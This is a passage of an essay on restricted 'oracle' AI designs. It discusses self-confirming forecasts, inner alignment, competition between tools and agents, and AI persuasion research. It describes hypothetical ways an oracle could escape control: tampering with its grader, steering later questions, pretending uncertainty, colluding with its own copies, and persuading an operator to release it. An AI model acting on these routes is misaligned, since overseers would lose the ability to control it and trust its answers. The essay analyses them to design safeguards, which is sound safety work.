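He then tried subtracting the average penalty on the other hidden answers, so that the oracle couldn't gain by making all of them easier to predict. He acknowledged that this would make no difference to ordinary training, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the answer being graded. Christiano, who received $50 for his criticism of the proposal, didn't think one could predict how a system will behave by working out which behavior earns the most reward. He thought one has to ask what kind of system the training would find. This objection also applies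 to the simpler entries.

### When a hostile system writes the text

Predicting human work is safe only if humans do the work. The flaw that won cousin_it $150 arises when they don't. Suppose that in the week after an erasure, a hostile AI takes control and writes the message to the past in place of the humans. An accurate prediction of that message might persuade people today to build the hostile AI early. This could happen even though the oracle is only predicting the text as well as it can.

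A hostile message could also come from much further in the future, passed back through a long series of oracles. During the week that the first oracle is predicting, people might consult a second oracle about the week after, and its answer could influence what they write. Cousin_it at first concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers, whether counterfactual or not. Someone replied that this was too categorical, because the oracles might still be the best option available if the risk were small enough.

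Short forecasts reduce the risk only if they don't form a chain. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of appearing in any given year. The chance that it appears in the week a single forecast covers is about 0.02%. But if weekly forecasts form an unbroken chain over the next 30 years, the chance that it appears in that time is about 26%.

One proposal from the discussion would break the chain by having operators stop using oracles for a week whenever an erasure hides a forecast for that week. The first oracle then predicts a week with no newer forecasts, so nothing from after that week can reach it. Insurance could compensate customers for the interruption, and it should be cheap at an erasure rate of 1%. Cousin_it called this a big improvement. But it still depends on the owners of other oracles pausing at the same time, and rivals are no more likely to do that than to coordinate their erasures.

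Dai noted another condition. The hostile AI exists in a world where the oracle's answer stayed hidden, but its message can do harm only in a world where people read the answer. It would therefore have to try to gain power in a world it isn't in, which some systems might do and others might not.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a longer study by Hubinger and colleagues, develops the idea of asking a predictive model for the most useful things humans would write. It warns that asking for exceptionally good work makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write instead. An extremely strong game of chess was probably played by two brilliant people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Similarly, if users ask what a complete solution to AI safety published next year would look like, the likeliest author may be an AI, possibly a hostile one. The study therefore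 considers asking only for what people could plausibly have produced.

Dai's forum question already does this. The oracle predicts what researchers will ordinarily post, and the only unusual assumption is the erasure. The risk is therefore no greater than the chance that a hostile system will be posting during that period. Dai suggested that if that chance seemed too high, the oracle could instead predict posts on a private forum used by a trusted research team. This would help less if the hostile system could persuade team members to write text that served its goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the same problem about filtering AI-written text out of training data.

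Even a small risk per text adds up with use. If each predicted text has a 0.02% chance of having a hostile author, users should expect to read one hostile text in every 5,000. Drawing posts at random avoids rewarding vagueness, but it would produce hostile posts at about this rate. A vague post that resembles many likely posts would be less useful, but a very unlikely author, such as a hostile one, would influence it less.

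One entrant proposed limiting that influence with differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The oracle would generate 100 messages, and people would see only a summary that a few hostile messages could barely change. That might work for a task like counting how many of the messages sound panicked. Dai objected that it would rule out all of his own entries, because a predicted research post is useful only if people can read its text.

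## How much safety do the restrictions buy?

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that a counterfactual oracle cannot influence the world when it would gain from doing so. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

Developers don't have to reward published answers, though. Ordinary training may already give much of the same protection for less.

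### Compared with ordinary training

Most prediction software comes from supervised learning. Developers collect examples with known answers, called labels, and adjust the system until its outputs are close to the labels. Dai's 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle as a version of this. The oracle learns from labels that its answers couldn't have affected, and it keeps learning after people start using it. Its training examples are a random sample of the questions they ask, so an erasure is just the selection of a question for training.

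Training on past data provides much of this safety without extra measures. A model trained on last year's share prices could not affect them, so its training never rewarded a self-confirming forecast, and nobody had to hide an answer. Dai considers supervised learning safer than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A system that can affect its own reward may learn to do that instead of the task.

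Erasures matter more when the future differs from the past. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano says a system trained once on old data can go wrong because conditions change or because it mistakes a coincidence in the data for a rule. For example, a system trained during ten years of low interest rates might never learn what high rates do to house prices. Grading a random sample of current questions would expose both faults, but Christiano thinks developers can usually use an easier method, such as occasionally collecting new data and retraining.

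Dai gives continued learning more weight, because an oracle that never stops learning can eventually adjust to any change. Dai admits that it might perform very badly in the meantime, possibly in harmful ways.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, gives another argument for erasures. Historical data contain no cases where the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome. A system that predicts what will happen once people read its forecast would therefore give the same answers on every past example as one that predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Developers couldn't tell which they had trained until people began to rely on it. Erasures push training towards the second kind of system, even though people usually do read the answers.

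Ordinary supervised learning seems to give nearly the same safety without losing any answers when forecasts don't affect what they predict, as with rainfall or a small firm whose forecasts have no influence. Erasures are easier to justify when many people act on the forecasts. Even then, developers could train the oracle on past data first, then erase only a small share of its answers to correct it.

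### What training leaves open

Armstrong and O'Rorke presented their two designs as safe and useful, a description Dai calls wrong or misleading. The reward formula determines which answers training favors, but not what the trained system will try to achieve. A system might do well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently later. Preventing this is the problem researchers call inner alignment.

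In the discussion below Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the grade, so a system looking for good grades has a reason to tamper with the machine. Dai's precaution of isolating the answer until a very simple program compares it with the label leaves little to attack. But Dai came to see a deeper problem, which is that developers can't tell from good grades whether a system is trying to bring its answer close to the label or to make the grader report a small distance. The two kinds of system behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper.

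Even a system that tried to reduce the true distance between its output and the label could do so by changing the label. Developers would need a system that tries to match the label while acting as if it couldn't change it. Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of system for training to find.

#### Does training produce an oracle that ignores later questions?

Both designs also assume that the oracle cares only about the current episode. A commenter called Ofer described a training method that could produce an oracle that cares about later episodes too. The developers scramble the model completely after every failure and leave it alone after every success, which should eventually produce a model that keeps succeeding. A model that uses today's answer to make tomorrow's question easier would tend to survive longer than one that doesn't, even though the developers check only the current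 episode.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, instead changes each of a model's internal numbers slightly, in whichever direction would have improved the current answer. Suppose a model could get a reward of 0.9 today but gives an answer that gets only 0.5, because that answer will make tomorrow's question easy. Gradient descent takes account only of the lost 0.4, so it pushes the model towards the answer that gets 0.9. Dai argued that this should gradually remove any tendency to favour later episodes. Ofer agreed that the scrambling argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep the models that perform best. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward within each episode.

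Hubinger was less confident. A system with a goal about results in general may be simpler than one whose goal stops at a boundary its developers drew, and training may favor the simpler system. He thought this especially plausible when the system's actions in one episode change the situation in the next, which makes the boundary messy. Dai replied that an oracle trained by supervised learning needn't take several steps within an episode, so it may not learn to plan ahead in a way that could extend to the next episode.

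Dai's argument seems the better one for an oracle trained only by gradient descent, but developers may add other steps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that a change in the training method can reveal incentives that a system had not previously acted on. A company that trains ten oracles and keeps the one with the best record over a year has added such a step, because selecting on that record rewards influence over later questions.

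Hudson and Treutlein consider it plausible that training will produce an oracle that ignores later episodes, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it. An oracle whose goal was the highest total accuracy over its lifetime would try to get people to ask a rapid stream of easy questions, while one whose goal was the lowest total error would try to get them to stop asking. Answers don't affect later questions in training, so either oracle could perform as well there as the one its developers wanted.

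#### Who controls the grade, and how good the predictions are

An oracle that cares only about its current grade can still give harmful answers if someone else will control that grade. The contest entry in which a hostile AI writes the text to be predicted is one case, but ordinary numbers are vulnerable too. Suppose a share will be worth 50, and there is a 1% chance that a hostile group will take over the price feed and enter 10,000. Under squared error, the oracle's best answer is

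0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 149.5

The oracle predicts the recorded price correctly but badly misleads its users. If the grader recorded any price above 100 as 100, the best answer would be 50.5. Limits like this work well for numbers, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for essays.

Dai also suggests that a very capable oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will at some point change its grades. It might then give answers that suit them. Dai also worries that a weaker oracle, unable to predict people exactly, might rely on a rough model of a person with human-like abilities but different values, and its answers could then reflect those values. More erasures would do little about any of these problems, since they arise in the episodes that get graded.

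### When people ask again, or ask another oracle

When an erasure hides an answer, the operators still want to know it, and Hudson and Treutlein expect them to ask the question again, perhaps in different words. If they read the new answer and act on it, the oracle has influenced the outcome used to grade the hidden one.

The obvious remedy is to stop asking until the outcome is known, but that can mean giving up far more than the one lost answer. Suppose a firm asks every day for the price of copper 90 days ahead, with an erasure rate of 1%. On average, it gets about 99 readable forecasts and then goes 90 days without one, so it has no new forecast on nearly half of all days. With an erasure rate of 0.1%, it would have no new forecast on about 8% of days, but the oracle would get far fewer grades.

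Other people's oracles cause the same problem, and their owners have no reason to stop asking them questions. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts what the price would be if its own answer were hidden but people could read the other's. If the oracles keep adjusting to each other, they can settle only on a forecast that comes true when people read it.

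Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulated companies show how large the effect could be. The one with a baseline profit of 6 made 4.2 plus 0.6 times whatever forecast people read. With two oracles, the profit used to grade oracle A depends on B's forecast, and the other way round:

a = 4.2 + 0.6b and b = 4.2 + 0.6a

Both equations hold only at a = b = 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was supposed to avoid. If each oracle's answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased, both are occasionally erased together, which lowers the forecast only to about 10.4. If a single random draw determined whether both answers were erased, each oracle would go back to forecasting 6.

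One limit on the damage is that neither oracle gains by steering people towards a particular outcome, because neither is rewarded for its own published answers. Two oracles predicting a bank run might settle on forecasting calm or panic, and no reward would favor either forecast. But users would lose the design's assurance that the question has only one correct answer.

Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the hypothetical worlds we know how to train an oracle to predict are less safe to ask about than some we don't. Operators can train an oracle to predict a world where its answer is hidden, because they can sometimes hide the answer and compare the prediction with what happens. A world where this oracle doesn't exist is harder to use, because people there might build another and ask it the same question. Predictions of a world where nobody can build any oracle would avoid that problem, but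 operators can't create such a world, even occasionally, to check them. They would also be useless for many questions, such as what AI policy to adopt.

As a compromise, the oracle could predict what would happen if people read a much simpler forecast instead of its own. Suppose the simple forecast for the company above is always 6. The oracle would predict 7.8, and when people read that, the actual profit would be 8.88. The error is 1.08, compared with 1.8 under the original design. Operators could presumably train for this by publishing the simple forecast whenever they erase the oracle's. Rival oracles would still interfere unless their owners did the same at the same time.

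### Scoring rules that need no hidden answers

Erasures would be unnecessary if some way of scoring published answers removed the incentive to influence events. But according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring forecasts assumes that a forecast can't affect its outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956.

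Dropping this assumption can have severe consequences. Suppose the chance of a strike is 15% plus half the probability an oracle forecasts. A forecast of 30% would be correct once published, but its expected penalty under squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.15 for a forecast of 0%. The oracle does best by announcing that there will be no strike, even though the real chance is then 15%.

Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for questions with two possible outcomes. If people don't react too strongly to a forecast, a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast can bring the best-scoring answer as close to the truth as users like. With one such rule, the oracle in the strike example would forecast 32%, and the real chance would be 31%. But under that rule, a tiny error near 67% is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a system trained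 with it might hardly learn to forecast near 50% at all. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of accuracy has a similar imbalance, and that no rule can achieve such accuracy when there are three or more outcomes.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, again for yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy alone isn't enough for safety, because when several forecasts would come true if published, the exponential rules still lead the oracle to prefer the highest or the lowest.

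Another approach keeps the scoring rule but changes how the system learns. Developers publish a forecast, observe what happens and then adjust the forecast towards that outcome. They treat the outcome as fixed, so the system is never rewarded for having changed it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this training leads to forecasts that are correct once published. In their bank-run example, a forecast that starts below 60% would gradually move to 10%, and one that starts above 60% would move to 90%. An unlucky starting point could therefore still cause a panic, even though the training does not reward causing one.

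#### Making two oracles compete

Hudson avoids hidden answers by having two or more predictors compete. The proposal is for someone who asks what each possible action would lead to and then picks the best one. With a single predictor, even a proper scoring rule can reward lying. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, a manager chooses between a project with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the manager picks the better project and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it says the better project has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the other one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

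Hudson's solution is to give each predictor its own score minus its rival's. The manager uses the more favorable forecast for each project. If A lies about the better project and B is honest, the manager still picks that project, and A's expected score is

−0.92 − (−0.69) = −0.23

while B gains the same amount. If both tell the same lie, the manager picks the worse project and both score 0, but either could have gained by being honest. Making the outcome more predictable helps nobody, since it raises both scores equally. Hudson proved that in any equilibrium the manager can identify the best action. In experiments in a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate, and the method removed manipulation that models had already learned faster than simply removing the incentive did.

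This would be much better than erasures for some decisions, because users read every answer and the forecast for the chosen action describes the world they live in. But Hudson's main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The method also needs a decision maker whose choice is the only way the forecasts affect events, so it doesn't suit a forecast published to thousands of investors who each make their own choices.

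Copies of the same model are a further problem. If each copy knows that the other will give the same answer, both will score 0 whatever they say, so neither has a reason to be honest. Hudson and Treutlein raise a related concern about single oracles. An oracle that treats its choice as evidence of what its past and future copies choose might cooperate with them, even if it cares only about the current question. Such an oracle could behave perfectly in training and still manipulate people later.

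### How much a limit on conversation helps

A low-bandwidth oracle can't include arguments for its answer. How much safety this restriction adds depends on how persuasive the system would be if it could write freely.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a policy before and after a text conversation. In the two studies with debaters, AI moved opinions by about 14 percentage points more than an unrelated conversation did. It beat the debaters by 6 points in the first study, and still beat them by 4 after they had spent about eight hours training against it.

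The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages from 294 words to about 55, and its advantage over the trained debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

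These results support limiting what an oracle can write, but a loose limit only partly reduces its persuasiveness. Slowing messages down and shortening them by about four-fifths removed only about 30% of the effect. An oracle that can only choose from a short list can't make arguments. Banning follow-up questions might matter less, since Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interacting with an AI is much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. An oracle that may write one long report could therefore be nearly as persuasive as one that holds a conversation.

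People are much harder to persuade in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One of them secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies carries over to the real world.

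The 1-point result is reassuring about an oracle that pursues a hidden aim while answering unrelated questions, because that oracle resembles the secretly persuasive chatbot. The result is less reassuring when users ask the oracle about a decision it would gain from influencing. For example, a team that asks whether to give the oracle internet access has raised the subject itself and wants to hear the arguments.

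Persuasion also fades, but some decisions can't be reversed. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Some months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity already had the money from the first. Similarly, an operator persuaded to release an oracle might regret it within a week but be unable to undo the release.

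All these figures are averages, but in Armstrong and O'Rorke's worst case, an argument has to convince only one person. If any one of 200 employees could release an oracle, an argument that convinced 1% of them would convince two. Requiring several people to approve the release separately would help against an argument that works on only a few employees, but not against one that works on nearly everyone.

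## Why did critics expect restricted oracles to be outcompeted?

In 2008, about nine years before the two restricted designs, readers commenting on *Dreams of Friendliness* objected that oracles would lose to agents. One of them, Tim Tyler, argued that an AI that only gives advice would affect the world very slowly because it keeps people in the loop. He thought someone with a different strategy would probably build a huge army of robots and overrun whoever had relied on advice. Another commenter, presumably the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala, made a similar point about competing corporations and nations.

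Other readers disagreed about the implications. One concluded that a safe AI is dangerous because it is safe, so its developers would have to rush when they most needed to think carefully. Another asked how efficiency would benefit a company president who had just handed the company over to an AI.

### Early versions of the objection

In an email exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a very capable AI that works like Google Maps. It would calculate and display the best course of action, and people would decide whether to follow it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that if several groups had such systems, each would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time its system spent waiting for the next human instruction.

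Karnofsky agreed that the competitive pressure existed but thought it hardly mattered. He expected the first group with such a system to ask it for something decisive, such as the design of a superweapon, and to win before anyone else caught up. In his view, even a greedy owner would have little reason to let the system act on its own.

They were imagining different uses. Taking an hour to read an answer doesn't matter if that one answer decides everything, but it would be ruinous if the advantage comes from making millions of small decisions. Tallinn also pointed out that an owner could easily switch from one use to the other by writing a simple program that keeps asking the oracle what to do next and carries out each answer. The program and the oracle together would be an agent.

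In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, and LessWrong reposted part of it as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one. He thought anyone who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be knowingly ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

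Most criticism of Karnofsky was about whether tools would be safe, but he was also wrong about ordinary software, which often acts without a person's approval. For example, computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically. People notice the programs that make suggestions because they deal with those directly.

Karnofsky also accepted that people could stop reviewing a tool's requests for data once experience showed the review was unnecessary. Dropping the review is sensible engineering, but it could also gradually turn an oracle into an agent.

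Armstrong's first contribution, *Tools versus agents* (2012), was mostly about safety too, but near the end it argued that tools work well for planning a route, while an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. Two years later, *Tools want to become agents* argued that the best plan for almost any goal would use the AI itself. A tool asked for the best plan might therefore recommend turning the tool into an agent, even if its owners had no competitors. A low-bandwidth oracle could recommend this only if someone had included it in the list of answers the oracle chooses from.

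Sotala and Yampolskiy made the objection more carefully in their survey, which began as a 2013 report. They argued that an AI free to act could serve its creators more effectively than a constrained one, which made universal adoption of the constraints less likely. This claim is weaker than saying that oracles would lose, since it could be true even if oracles had 90% of the market. But it was enough for their argument, because a few dangerous agents could do great harm however many people used oracles.

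Critics also expected owners to turn their oracles into agents. High-frequency trading programs already made decisions in fractions of a second, and some missile-defense systems gave their operators only seconds to accept or override a plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over decisions wherever the stakes are high, opponents are competing and speed is essential, as in warfare, fraud detection and corporate management. Corporate management is a less convincing example, since a company deciding where to build a factory can usually wait a day.

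### People as the bottleneck

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gave the fullest version of the objection. Gwern uses "tool" to mean an AI that only computes answers, which people then review and carry out, so oracles count as tools. The essay makes an economic argument, an argument about intelligence, and a short logical argument that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool.

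The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people account for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes s times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/h. If people's work takes up half of the original time, the process can never become more than twice as fast. If it takes up a tenth, the limit is ten times as fast.

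The incentive to remove people also grows as the machine improves. Suppose the machine and the person each take an hour per decision at first.

| Machine's speed | Time per decision | Person's share of the time | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 hours | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.1 hours | 91% | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.01 hours | 99% | 101 times |

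An owner who sees little reason to remove the person this year may therefore see a very strong reason after a few upgrades, even if the person works as well as ever. Gwern adds that owners might accept an agent that makes worse decisions if it is much faster or cheaper.

People can also become the weaker part of the team. In advanced chess, where a person and a computer play together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later they mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move. The case for removing the person is unusually strong in chess, though, because the rules define what counts as winning. A person reviewing a business plan can also object that it pursues the wrong goal.

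#### How far Amdahl's law applies

Amdahl's law limits how fast a single piece of work can go, but people can still work on many separate pieces at once. A company with 1,000 unrelated questions can avoid much of the delay by paying 100 reviewers to work in parallel. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help a trading firm that has to react before the price changes.

Other parts of the work may also be slow. Suppose people spend a week choosing which drug to test and the trial takes three years. An agent that chose instantly would save only about 0.6% of the total time, since it would still have to wait for the trial.

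The law doesn't count the cost of failures either. Suppose a trading firm earns 1 unit per trade before errors, and unchecked errors cost x per trade on average. A person would prevent 90% of those losses but would take as long as the machine. In the time it takes to make one checked trade, an agent could make two, so the profits are

agent: 2 − 2x

checked system: 1 − 0.1x

Ignoring wages, the agent is more profitable unless errors cost more than about 0.53 per trade, or over half of the firm's earnings. If the machine were 10 times faster, the agent would make 11 trades in the time one checked trade takes, and errors would have to cost about 92% of earnings for checking to be more profitable. A firm could therefore profit from an agent that fails often.

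But a single failure can be too large for this kind of averaging. In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern doesn't find this surprising, because no high-frequency trading firm could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable. The calculation also omits losses to anyone outside the firm. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in the stock market that automated trading contributed to. A firm has less reason to pay for protection against losses that fall on other investors.

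Owners can also keep a person in the process while removing most of the delay. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a concern that as the medical profession came to trust APACHE, a program that advises doctors on treatment, doctors might start following its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. If users approved each of an oracle's recommendations in two seconds without checking it, the oracle could compete on speed, but their approval would add almost no protection.

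Gwern's economic argument is strongest for fast decisions against opponents and for large numbers of low-cost decisions where wages matter. It is much weaker for rare decisions whose consequences take years to appear. Gwern also accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

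Gwern argues that agents would be faster than oracles and would also give better answers, because learning and thinking both involve choices that a system can learn to make well. If agents were only faster, people could still prefer oracles for difficult questions.

A system can make some of the choices while it works on a single question, such as which parts of a picture to examine closely, when to stop calculating and what to look up in its memory. Others occur in training, such as which examples to study next or how to arrange the network itself. A system with access to the outside world can also choose what data to collect and which experiments to run.

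Choosing what to test can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point to within 1 degree and knows only that it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing temperatures at random would take roughly 1,000 tests, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take 10. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Few real problems are this simple, and the gains are usually smaller.

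Data collected by others can also leave out important cases. Gwern notes that Go programs trained only on human games can have serious trouble with an opponent who copies their moves. Good players rarely copy moves this way, so the training data contains few examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

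These are good reasons to let a system make choices, but most of the choices do not require an agent in the usual sense, so an oracle can make them too. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. Choices about what to examine and how long to calculate also take place inside a computer, and language models that only answer questions make them routinely.

This leaves collecting data and running experiments, where an agent does have an advantage. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend what data to collect and explain why, and people could then collect it. If each experiment takes a month, an extra hour for someone to read the recommendation adds little delay. But if a robot arm has to learn to grip objects through thousands of small attempts, asking permission for each one would be impractical.

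#### How much comes from prediction alone

One reply to Gwern is that agents are useful and people will build them, but most of their intelligence doesn't come from acting. Developers spend most of a language model's training computation on predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text. In a model like GPT-3.5, on this account, prediction took 99.9% of the computation, and a small amount of further training turned the result into a helpful chatbot. Very large predictors would then supply most of the intelligence, and developers would adapt them to act where that was useful.

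This is a good answer to the claim that a system has to act to become intelligent. It doesn't answer the economic argument, because an owner could still use the same predictor inside an agent and avoid waiting for people. The 99.9% is a share of computation and doesn't measure usefulness. The last 0.1% turned a program that continues a text into one that people wanted to use. The figure also describes GPT-3.5, so it may not hold for models trained with more trial and error.

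The reply is encouraging for restricted oracles, because an oracle trained first on past data would start with nearly all the knowledge an agent has.

A related argument is that specialized systems will do better than general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers usually pictured advanced AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal. According to *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the report, a superintelligent Google Translate could translate better than any human without wanting to take over the world, or even to improve at translating. A vast range of such services could exist before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. Gwern reads Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

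This is plausible for translation, but translation apps don't wait for a person to approve each sentence. If the narrow services that win the market are those that work unsupervised, their success might not help oracles much.

### An agent can always choose not to act

Gwern's logical argument is that agents are a "superset" of tools. An agent could give an answer and do nothing else, so it can match a tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V the value of a strategy, then

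max V over A ≥ max V over T

This must be true, since adding options can't make the best one worse. But it applies to the best possible agent, and a real agent has to learn which option is best. Gwern acknowledges this, and assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

Those assumptions can fail when mistakes cause large losses. Suppose acting adds 1 unit of value to an average task, but once in 1,000 tasks the agent acts when it should have done nothing and loses 2,000 units. On average, the agent gains 1 unit per task and loses 2, so the tool is better. More experience might make the error rarer, but an agent that learns by trial and error may have to make the mistake before it can learn to avoid it, and some mistakes would bankrupt its owner the first time.

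Being unable to act can also be an advantage. Banks put time locks on their safes so that robbers gain nothing by threatening the staff. Similarly, a hospital might prefer a system that can't change prescriptions to one that can but isn't supposed to, because it would have to worry about the second system even if both always behaved the same way.

The same argument applies to restricted and unrestricted oracles, since an unrestricted oracle could choose to answer only "yes" or "no". Its answers might then match a low-bandwidth oracle's. But users of a low-bandwidth oracle know that it couldn't have written them an argument, and users of a counterfactual oracle know that it received no reward for the answers they read. An unrestricted oracle can give the same answers without giving its users either assurance. Whether these assurances help restricted oracles compete depends on whether buyers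 will pay for them.

### The additional handicaps of restricted oracles

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed their designs in 2017, so the earlier critics were writing about ordinary oracles. A restricted oracle is slowed by human readers in the same way and has several other disadvantages.

| Restriction | Design | Handicap | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up questions | Both | A badly worded question wastes an episode | Having other people check the wording first |
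| Grades only for erased answers | Counterfactual | The oracle learns slowly from new outcomes | Training on past data, and more questions per erasure |
| A grade before the next part of a long question | Low-bandwidth | Long searches can take years | Questions that events or machines settle quickly |
| No choice of experiments | Both | The oracle learns from what people happen to ask and test | People running experiments that it recommends |
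| A fixed list of answers | Low-bandwidth | People have to think of every option | Longer lists, at some cost in safety |

For the low-bandwidth oracle, grading an answer can take much longer than reading it. Suppose a person spends an hour on each step of a search, and grading takes another week. Each step then takes 169 hours, and removing the person would save only 0.6% of that time. If users could ask the next question without waiting for the grade, each step would take one hour and the search would go 169 times as fast. Most of the delay comes from the restriction, so even an unrestricted oracle that still relied on a person would easily outcompete the restricted one.

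The counterfactual oracle causes delays less often, because users read most of its answers immediately. With an erasure rate of 1%, a chain of ten questions has about a 10% chance of losing at least one answer. If users then have to wait 90 days for the outcome before they can safely ask again, a project that should have taken an afternoon takes about three months. A company with many projects could plan for such delays, but they would be hard to accept for a single urgent project.

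Losing the chance to ask follow-up questions may matter less than it seems. If one question in five were badly worded, and each new attempt had the same chance of failing, users would need an average of 1.25 attempts per question. That would be a nuisance if answers took a minute, but it would make the project a quarter longer if each mistake took a week to notice.

#### The conflict with choosing one's own data

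Gwern argues that choosing its own data helps a system become more intelligent. Such a system would ask for grades on the questions it is least sure about. The counterfactual oracle cannot request grades this way, because a random draw decides which of its answers get one, and its safety depends on being unable to predict or influence that draw.

In the melting-point example, learning from random tests took about 1,000 results instead of 10. With an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle learning this way would need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 grades.

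Operators could recover some of the loss by choosing the questions themselves. A separate program could add questions on the subjects where the oracle's forecasts were least certain, while leaving the draw random. An oracle that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to interfere, but one that cared about later episodes might pretend to be uncertain to get easier questions.

A low-bandwidth oracle can help to choose experiments directly, since people can list 32 of them and ask which to run next.

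#### When the market rewards influence

Competition may also reward the influence that both restricted designs are meant to discourage. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. It then adopted a reinforcement learning method that accounted for how a recommendation affected what the user did afterwards. In 2019 the work's lead author called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

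A recommender rewarded only for predictions that nobody saw could not have learned to influence users in this way. In this case that influence produced the commercial gain, so a company that gave it up would have had a worse product by its own measure. A restricted oracle would give up less when forecasting the price of copper, because someone who wants an accurate forecast isn't asking for this kind of influence.

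A company could also undo the restriction without noticing. Gwern suspects that Google constantly tests different versions of Google Maps and keeps the ones people use more. If so, a program designed as a tool is in effect pursuing more traffic and advertising revenue. Similarly, the maker of a counterfactual oracle could follow every rule about erasures, then sell whichever of ten versions customers used most, and so still select for influence over readers.

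### Costs paid once and costs paid with every answer

Gwern claims that agents eventually perform better than tools, and that the gap probably grows as computers improve and tasks become harder and more valuable. He does not claim that agents are cheaper to develop. They are harder to build, and training them can take much more computation. They may need more data or less, depending on whether the savings from choosing good examples outweigh the data needed to learn how to choose. A developer with a small budget might therefore do better with a tool even if Gwern is right.

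The two restricted designs have nearly opposite drawbacks. The counterfactual oracle is handicapped mainly in training, because it is graded on only a small share of its answers. Once it has learned enough, it can predict what would happen if nobody read its answer as well as any other system could. Readers still lose a few answers and have to allow for their own reaction to the forecast. The low-bandwidth oracle is graded on every answer, so the restriction may not make training any harder. But each answer remains limited to the list of allowed answers, however capable the oracle becomes.

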